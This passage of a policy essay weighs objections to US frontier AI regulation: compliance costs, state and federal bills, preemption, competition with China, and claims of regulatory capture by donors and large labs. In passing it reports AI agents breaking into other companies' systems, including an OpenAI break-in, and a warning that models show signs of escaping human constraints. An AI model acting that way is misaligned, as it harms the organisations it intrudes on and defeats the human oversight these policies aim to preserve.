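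Legislators have mostly answered this objection with size thresholds. S.B. 53 keeps its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but only if they train a model above the law's computing threshold, which few start-ups could afford to do. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Perault published both essays early in 2025, before California passed S.B. 53. But anyone who now says that such laws will impose heavy paperwork on a three-person start-up, as opponents said of S.B. 1047, is wrong.

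Thresholds don't remove every cost to smaller firms. Start-ups that build on someone else's model may pay more for it or get it later. A company just above the threshold can also face large penalties. Under the Kill Switch bill, defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

Open-weight models are a harder case because a developer cannot recall weights it has published, so it cannot obey an order to shut down every copy. A revenue threshold would exempt a small laboratory, but not a large company like Amazon or Nvidia if it releases a powerful enough model. The a16z podcast contends that uncertainty about regulation is already discouraging open releases. This is plausible, and supporters of a shutdown rule could partly address the concern by limiting the duty to systems that the company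 itself runs, though the rule would then not cover copies that others run.

Audits raise another concern that has little to do with size. A federal draft of June 2026 proposed licensed outside auditors and fines of $1 million per violation. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

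Supporters reply that large companies have already promised most of this. The voluntary accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in September includes internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A law requiring an auditor therefore adds little burden for a company that is paying one anyway.

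Making a company's safety plan legally binding does reduce flexibility. A company can revise a voluntary plan as soon as a test turns out to be useless. If a court can enforce every sentence, the company's lawyers may make the plan vaguer. But a company can also drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead, which is when the promise matters most, so supporters of binding rules want to limit the flexibility that companies value.

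### The patchwork of state laws

Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. Perault asks readers to imagine a messaging app that changes whenever its owner crosses a state line. He adds that Texas and California did not set America's policy in the space race. The Cato Institute worries about nearly the opposite, that a single law passed in Denver or Sacramento "could become de facto federal regulation".

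These two worries are in tension. If companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, they have one standard in practice and avoid the cost of obeying fifty sets of rules. The remaining complaint, that Californians are making rules for Texans, is a reasonable one about democracy.

The patchwork of state laws on frontier models was still small in October 2026. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted such laws, and all three laws deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Cato's figure of more than 1,000 state bills in the last two sessions covers AI of every kind, and most bills never become law. The enacted laws differ, but the differences are manageable. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when lives are in danger, should meet both New York's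 and California's deadlines.

Many of the worst examples come from outside AI risk policy. The only state law that Trump's order names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. At a Washington panel in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that some children's online safety laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Companies can't comply with contradictory rules by following the stricter one, but the frontier laws don't contradict one another in that way.

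Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the same panel that states stepped in because Congress had not acted. His bill would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states keep regulating children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This division is close to what a16z asks for, except that he will not give up state rules on frontier models before federal ones exist.

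The patchwork argument may become stronger in 2027. California's outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended letting the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research, and his successor has pledged to follow through. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company can adjust its reporting deadlines for California without affecting anyone else, but Cato's worry is serious for a rule like the research cap. A company can't obey that cap in California without slowing the model that Texans will use, unless it moves the research, and Wiblin doubts that companies could move their researchers out of the state within months.

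### The fight over federal preemption

Supporters of federal preemption first presented it as a way to buy time. In February 2025, Perault pointed to a House task force's idea of a temporary moratorium on state AI laws, during which researchers could study the costs and benefits of regulation. By June the Senate Commerce Committee was working on a ten-year ban. Senate rules keep provisions with little bearing on the budget out of budget bills, so the committee rewrote the ban as a condition for states to receive funds from a federal broadband programme, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

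Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again (Leicht 2026, *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*). Trump's order, signed on 11 December 2025, bypassed Congress. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with listed laws would lose part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. The order also asked for a proposed federal law that would not override state rules on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

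A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Lieu's office said the day after the order that only Congress could set a framework that does so. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January, the date Faegre Drinker gave in *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). Sanders and Schneier exaggerated when they wrote, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), that the order had "neutered" the states. Leicht thought court battles might leave the order with only a vague chilling effect.

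In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people use their models to commit crimes. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their power over zoning. The framework also asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator. On catastrophic risk, it wanted national security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for the dangers, but it proposed no new duties for developers. For catastrophic risk, the proposal would therefore have left developers with little or no standard to meet, rather than making fifty states' rules consistent.

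In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and senior officials began to take the danger more seriously, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). In early June, Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that the sweeping override made it worse than nothing as written. Fiefia objected to such an override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

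The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

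Two other proposals followed the same principle. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, also on 19 November, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, praises it for leaving room for "Utah and other states". All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how they would do it, as Hashim and colleagues explain:

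| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding federal safety standards |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let the regulator require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim considers this delay the act's biggest problem.

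Leicht predicted early in 2026 that Democrats could wait for the next Congress and get better terms. So far he has been right. In the summer, the industry could have had a national standard in return for accepting audits. The December bills contain stricter rules and don't protect the industry from stronger state laws. But none of them is law, and AP reports that lawmakers still disagree about preemption. A federal floor would not end the patchwork, since any state could build on it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued on the December panel that Congress could deal with most of the problem by matching the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to add their own. Schruers wants consistency without unnecessary barriers, and a national law that copied the strictest state would give him only the consistency.

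### The race with China

Trump's order describes a race with adversaries "for supremacy" that American companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. Perault argues that they could lose if they have to spend their resources on fifty sets of rules, because their products would get worse and users would switch to foreign ones. He was writing days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed Washington. The argument also has a military version. McGuire, who works on China at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the side with the better AI model to hold a decisive advantage in future wars.

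Yet McGuire supports safety testing before release. He argues that if the United States keeps advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud computing and its own models from China, it gains the "strategic space" to regulate at home without giving up its lead. He also thinks delaying regulation is bad for competitiveness, because a backlash will keep building and Congress may respond to a crisis with a hasty law that does more damage than a considered one would do now.

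His reply to the China argument depends on export controls working, and there are reasons to doubt that they work well. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties later pushed for tighter controls in the year-end defence bill. The case weakens the assumption that the controls have held so far. It also undercuts officials who say a safety plan would be too great a handicap in the race with China, because critics in both parties fault how those officials have policed chip sales there.

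The other reply is that the two countries could slow down together, the kind of effort that the petition *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to back. A House bill that responds to the petition, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government track how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In a proposal of 30 November, which Common Dreams covered in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he still argued for going slowly enough to keep AI safe. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development, and models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. An AI agreement might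 be harder to check than a nuclear one, because inspectors can count missiles, but a training run looks from the outside much like any other work in a data centre.

Supporters of AI rules can cite some of China's own statements in reply. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) from the Chinese outlet ifeng. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

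This is evidence against the view that China doesn't care about safety, but it is much weaker evidence that China would give up an advantage. The planning agency has announced standards but not yet written them, and a warning in a party journal does not bind any laboratory. Beijing could also have its own reasons to emphasise loss of control, such as tightening its grip on Chinese companies or encouraging Americans to slow down. Few people in Beijing would accept Washington's voluntary accord as proof of American restraint, and the same caution applies to China's statements.

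### Measuring the cost

The argument that compliance costs are large includes very few numbers. Neither Trump's order, nor the two Perault essays, nor a16z's roadmap estimates what a company would spend to comply with a law on frontier models. Jacobs and her co-sponsors gave no estimate for the SAFE AI Act when they announced it. The $1 million in the start-up example is only an illustration. Real figures would have to come from the companies, which know how many hours their lawyers and engineers spend on S.B. 53.

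The AI industry has not obviously collapsed in the year since S.B. 53 took effect. Anthropic announced Mythos about three months after the law took effect and was preparing to sell shares to the public in November. In his order, Trump boasts of trillions of dollars in AI investment. He signed it at the end of a busy year for state AI bills, so the prospect of state laws evidently did not scare investors off. But this evidence can't show whether companies would have moved faster without S.B. 53.

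Counting model releases doesn't solve the problem, since companies also hold models back for their own reasons. McGuire notes that the leading American labs withhold their most advanced models from the public for fear of misuse, though no law requires it. Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A researcher who attributed late releases to S.B. 53 would be blaming the law for the companies' own caution. Federal pressure makes the law's effect even harder to isolate. Hashim considers the administration's current approach to be, in effect, a system of approval before release, which would delay models in every state.

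The best-documented resistance is to building data centres. Cato links local votes against them to the risk that investment will go abroad, and mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, but doesn't show that the votes caused the expansion. A town's refusal of a data centre also isn't evidence of what it costs to publish a safety plan, so it would be a mistake to count the two together as the cost of "AI regulation".

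The evidence is weakest on small firms. Schruers expects some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard. Researchers could check this by counting withdrawals and asking why they happened. They would need to separate the effects of frontier laws from those of age-verification and privacy laws, which reach far more companies. They would also need to include start-ups that rent models, since the frontier laws don't directly burden them.

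### What the disagreement turns on

Let L be the American lead in months, d the delay that a rule causes, and s the time by which China slows down over the same period, whether by choice or for lack of chips. The lead that remains is

L − d + s

A duty to publish a safety plan makes d close to zero, especially for a company that already has one, so the China argument has almost no force against S.B. 53. It has much more against a slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is six months, that a company builds two generations of models a year, and that Amodei's waiting period delays each generation by its full length. A 60-day wait would add about four months of delay a year. A 90-day wait would add about six, which would eliminate the lead within a year if s were zero. The real delay would probably be smaller, because engineers can do other work while they wait, but the example shows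 why someone could support disclosure and still oppose pacing.

Opponents usually assume that s is zero and that d is large even for modest rules. Supporters tend to assume that d is small, or that s will grow once the United States leads by example. Both sides could do more to test these assumptions. Companies could record how many days each legal duty adds to a release, separately from delays they chose themselves, and let an outside auditor check the record. Researchers could compare firms just above and just below the $500 million line, though there are very few of them.

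The first things to watch are whether China's promised standards become binding on its leading laboratories and whether any of them delays a model on safety grounds. Washington could also test reciprocity by proposing that the two governments exchange reports of serious AI incidents. Neither side would give up any lead by doing so. If China refused even that, opponents of unilateral limits would have a better argument than they have now, and if it cooperated, supporters would have initial evidence that larger agreements are possible.

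## The objection that AI risk policy serves its funders and the largest companies

A safety rule could be bad because it mainly protects the companies that asked for it, even if it costs very little and leaves the American lead over China intact. People who object to AI risk policy on this ground usually say both that the largest AI companies want regulation because it will hurt their competitors more than themselves, and that a few rich donors have paid for most of the alarm about AI. Someone can accept either claim without the other, and the two need different evidence.

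### How capture works

In the textbook case of regulatory capture, an industry gains control of its own regulator. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which chose the airlines that could fly the main American routes and let in no new major carrier in 40 years. The existing airlines had a strong reason to lobby the board, and nobody lobbied for their potential competitors because those airlines did not exist yet.

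Fixed compliance costs can have a similar effect even when officials are honest, because they burden small firms most. A large company may therefore gain from a rule that costs it money. Anthropic's sales were running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). Suppose a rule costs the company $50 million a year, and it keeps 50 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. The company breaks even if the rule stops rivals from taking $100 million of its sales a year, about 0.15% of the total. If the rule protects more than that, the company would want it whether or not it believed in the danger.

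Licences can shut rivals out altogether. A new company has to wait for permission before it earns anything, while an established company keeps selling the model it already has. Sacks calls licensing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But health inspectors look for well-known hazards, and there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. An AI regulator would have to use much more judgement, which gives companies more opportunity to influence its decisions.

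The regulator would also need experts, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies or for nonprofits that share their investors. In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators desks and access badges at the labs, and named METR as a suitable group. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even an honest evaluator with such ties may miss some dangers if it shares the company's view of which ones matter and tests only for those.

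A policy captured by large companies can still benefit the public. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a partisan blog post, recounts how the big Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it got American meat back into European markets. In 1906 they fought mainly over who would pay for a stricter system, and they won. The Treasury kept paying the inspectors, and the rules were extended to smaller packers. The law benefited the big packers and also gave the public inspected meat.

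### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known version of the charge against AI regulation is in Andreessen (2023). *Why AI Will Save the World* borrows an idea from economists about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it because it shut down their legal competitors. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI are people who truly believe in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a government-approved cartel. He thinks the Baptists supply the moral case but the bootleggers shape the details and win, even when the Baptists are right.

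His main precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers promoted it as a fix for banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks co-opted it. The largest banks did grow afterwards, but several had already grown a great deal by taking over failing rivals in 2008, so their size is poor evidence of the act's effect.

The argument fit some of the facts of 2023. Fortune (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he opposed regulatory capture while recommending licences for AI systems above a certain capability. OpenAI was then the leading company, and a licence would have been a greater obstacle to companies trying to catch up.

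However, Andreessen stretches the category too far when he adds that anyone who draws a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Almost everyone who studies a danger full time gets paid for it, including earthquake researchers. By the same standard, a venture capitalist who owns stakes in AI companies and campaigns against rules on them is also a bootlegger. Andreessen concedes that questioning people's motives isn't enough, and he goes on to argue against the risk itself.

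### The money behind the warnings

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, made the most detailed case about funding. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 and given nearly $3 million for its first fellows. The three senators who led on AI under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

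Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, that year, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's four-member board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former head, was married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

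Much of this was public, and Horizon named its fellows on its website. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for such fellows, and other organisations do the same. But Open Philanthropy would not tell Politico how much it had spent on the fellows in total. A RAND researcher sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final. Horizon's director said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

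At least some effective altruists deliberately aimed to place sympathetic people in government. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee* quotes a 2017 speech in which Matheny told an EA audience that even "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence". A RAND spokesperson said that Matheny was interested in encouraging young people to enter public service.

The further claim that the network existed to enrich AI companies is a fairly weak inference. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Congress has passed no licensing law in the three years since, which suggests that the network had less influence in Washington than critics claimed. The conflict of interest was still real. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the congressional ethics office, told Politico that there should be full disclosure of where the fellows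 came from.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology and culture, has mapped the wider network. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she treats the movement's turn from global poverty to AI as a deception. Her map, as Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, describes it, includes hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Wojick, in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, a polemic against UN regulation, quotes a narrower total from her work. A much larger one comes from the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, in Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Critics often quote these figures as though they measured the same thing:

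| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost $500 million | Weiss-Blatt, quoted by Wojick | Coefficient Giving's grants to 36 groups |
| More than $530 million | Justen | Coefficient Giving's spending on AI risk since 2016 |
| More than $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt, quoted by Roytburg | Several donors' spending on existential risk from AI |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project, quoted by Washington Examiner | Six years of EA-linked grants, lobbying and left-of-centre causes |

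The first two roughly agree and are probably the safest to use. The last one includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

Even the smaller totals support a serious objection that doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. If a think tank, a protest group, a journalist and a safety evaluator all give the same warning, a senator may count four independent opinions. If one foundation pays all four, the senator should count fewer. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of EA, told Roytburg that the groups on the map are fragmented and that a shared vocabulary doesn't prove coordination. That is true, but a funder can shape a field without coordinating anyone, by deciding who can afford to work in it.

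Some EA supporters more or less agree. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a genetics researcher at an EA conference said nobody would take AI safety very seriously today without the movement's pioneers. The money did help to build the field, but that doesn't settle whether the field is wrong.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in reply to a post by its co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei had rebutted the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman had defended the company.

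The following month Sacks broadened his attack, citing Weiss-Blatt's research and writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. By September 2026 this was close to an official position. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by one of Trump's political advisers. The memo described EA as having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of preferring shrimp to families. It listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, but did not connect any of them directly to Amodei.

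The ties between EA and Anthropic are well documented. Besides the marriage and the board seat, The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts that Amodei once shared a home with Karnofsky and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor. Anthropic's leaders now say they are not effective altruists. That may well be how they see themselves, but the connections are still relevant, and the company would be more convincing if it acknowledged them.

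Nobody has shown that these ties make Anthropic's safety proposals a commercial scheme. Sacks infers that from what the proposals would do to competitors. The EA ties complicate his story, since they suggest that Anthropic's founders worried about AI before they had a company to protect. In Andreessen's terms, they look more like Baptists, the sincere believers in regulation, who later gained a financial interest in it.

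### The Tarbell fellowships

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of early-career reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given it between $100,000 and $1 million.

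The dispute became public through an NBC story about legal threats OpenAI had sent to nonprofits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the nonprofits in it was the Future of Life Institute. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting, and that NBC then added a disclosure. NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but the omission did not make the story false.

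The Examiner went further and suggested that the money shapes coverage. Its review of the 2025 fellows' articles found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects, but it did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also write about those subjects. The review's examples include chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating and the energy use of data centres, which also concern people who do not fear extinction. Tarbell says that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy, and some fellows' stories have been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic.

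There is still reason for caution, because when newsrooms shrink and outside donors pay for reporters on one subject, the donors influence how much coverage it gets, even if they never see an article. NBC announced major layoffs a month after taking on its fellow. Tani, whose own outlet briefly had a fellow, thinks editors should be wary of such funding at a time of very low trust in the media.

### Humans First

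Humans First presented itself in March 2026 as a nonpartisan movement of ordinary people. Within weeks, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, accused it of astroturfing, or paid activity made to look like grassroots opinion. Sacks shared the article in a post that got more than 21 million views.

Some of the accusation is correct. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January. The centre incubated it and lent it money, as an organiser confirmed in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. By early 2024 the centre had received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

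In April the group stopped being nonpartisan and became a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The progressives were to start a separate body. The Dossier took the change as a confession. Kremer told the Washington Examiner in May that the left and right work too differently. Also in May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking the president to have powerful models examined and approved before release.

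Kremer says that Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the centre for several years. Both claims could be true even if some of his earlier money helped the group indirectly, through the centre's loan. By August Humans First had not repaid the loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. She could end much of the argument by publishing the figure.

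Other parts of the accusation don't hold up. Schachtel called the group a "censorship vehicle" but gave no example of speech that it wanted to suppress. A Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in one of the group's photographs were AI-generated. People with EA funding started the organisation, but Transformer's reporter found that most people at a New Jersey protest it co-hosted knew little about it beyond its name and had come to oppose a local data centre.

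The same pattern may be repeating. Irreplaceable, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, advertised $2,000 a week for student organisers and names no donors on its website, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety. Paying organisers is normal in politics, but not naming the donors invites the charge that the group serves them.

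### Testing the capture theory

If large companies wanted AI risk policy as a shield against competition, most of them should support it, but their record is mixed. OpenAI called for licences in 2023, but Clark of Anthropic opposed them that June because licensing "looks like picking winners". OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed S.B. 1047, while Anthropic gave it only lukewarm support after amendments. Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53. According to the Hindustan Times, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk persuaded Trump in 2026 to stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator, even though companies can often capture a regulator that depends on their money.

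Companies also change their positions on regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, by June 2026, executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised interventions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules as well as four California bills, according to Malone News.

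These positions partly follow commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and loses sales if anyone slows down, while Meta gives away models that compete with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Those two companies now lead the field and are also the ones asking for rules. This gives the capture theory some support, but its defenders make it hard to refute by calling a company's support for a rule capture and calling a company that opposes the rule a victim of capture.

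The content of the rules is a better test. A company that wanted to keep small rivals out would ask for rules that applied to everyone. Amodei says that Anthropic tries to do the reverse. Kahn reports his point that many of the rules Anthropic favours exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The $500 million revenue threshold in S.B. 53 is an exemption of this kind. Townhall argues that Anthropic would pass an approval process based on model size and start-ups would not, but a start-up with small models would not need approval.

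The argument is stronger for a company that wants to build a frontier model and catch up with the leaders. It would face the full set of rules just as it became a threat to them. But its spending on computing power would probably far exceed the cost of a published safety plan. A licence that took a year to obtain would be a bigger obstacle. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who worries about AI's present harms, agreed with Andreessen about licences. She told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them further.

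Townhall makes the better point that Amodei calls for transparency and outside audits in his essay but never mentions product liability, which grows with a company's sales and so would cost Anthropic far more than a start-up.

If companies spread fear as marketing, we would expect them to encourage their staff to talk about it. But thezvi observes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current staff from speaking, so interviews with lab employees about existential risk come mostly from people who have left. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 before accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic was also preparing to list the backlash against AI as a risk to investors. This evidence weakens the marketing theory but doesn't disprove it, because a company can benefit from looking powerful and still be hurt by public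 fear.

Sacks blamed "propaganda money" for the fact that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. If he were right, the gap should have been smaller before the money was spent. But in an Ipsos survey published in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the figures were 78% and 35%. The gap was almost as wide then, and American opinion had since become slightly more favourable. EA donors were already funding AI research and think tanks by 2022, so the survey doesn't entirely predate the spending, but hardly any of that work had reached the general public.

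Donors' money could have had more influence on the specific fear of extinction. In late 2025, Adelstein thought that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs instead. By September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But that year's warnings came from many directions. Labs had disclosed that their agents were breaking into other companies, and their chief executives were asking for a slowdown. It would be very hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the news.

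### Why a motive doesn't settle the question

A paid speaker can be right, but the payment should affect how much the speaker's word counts. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A paid advocate would probably warn about it either way, perhaps 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% if it isn't, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%. Now suppose an employee gives up a well-paid job to issue the warning, which someone would do 20% of the time if the danger were real and 2% if it weren't. That warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%.

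The numbers are invented, but they show two limits of the funding charge. First, learning that an advocate was paid removes a reason to believe the warning without giving a reason to think it false, and the estimate never drops below 10%. Second, the calculation applies only to claims that listeners must take on trust. Hugging Face's own systems detected OpenAI's break-in, so nobody needs to know who funds AI safety groups to believe that it happened.

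Disclosure matters because listeners need it to do this kind of discounting. Coxon gave up a job, which makes his warning more credible. Townhall adds that he had been at Anthropic for no more than four months and had accepted a scholarship in 2022 from Moskovitz's foundation. Both facts make his resignation weaker evidence than a long-serving employee's with no such connection, but they don't show that anyone paid him to resign.

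Other critics have treated almost any connection as proof of coordination. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the student-run Stanford Review, alleges a premeditated campaign behind *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation. Its evidence includes who has an account on an EA forum and who once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, an organisation that promotes technological progress. Two nonprofits did support the petition, and the Review is right to report their donors. But advocates who know one another and react to the same news will look coordinated even if nobody directs them.

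### The same standard for opponents

Opponents of AI risk policy have at least as much money at stake. Sacks kept some AI investments while he advised the president, because the government ethics office required his firm to sell only part of its holdings. His firm's portfolio includes SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Other officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, the Hindustan Times reports. Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Schachtel, who accused Humans First of hiding its backers, is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which sides with Sacks.

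These interests are documented, but it is only an inference that they explain what Sacks and Schachtel believe. Sacks may have invested in AI because he was optimistic about it, just as Moskovitz may have funded AI safety because he was worried. Anyone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because of its investors should dismiss Sacks's reassurances for the same reason. It would be better to discount both and look at the arguments.

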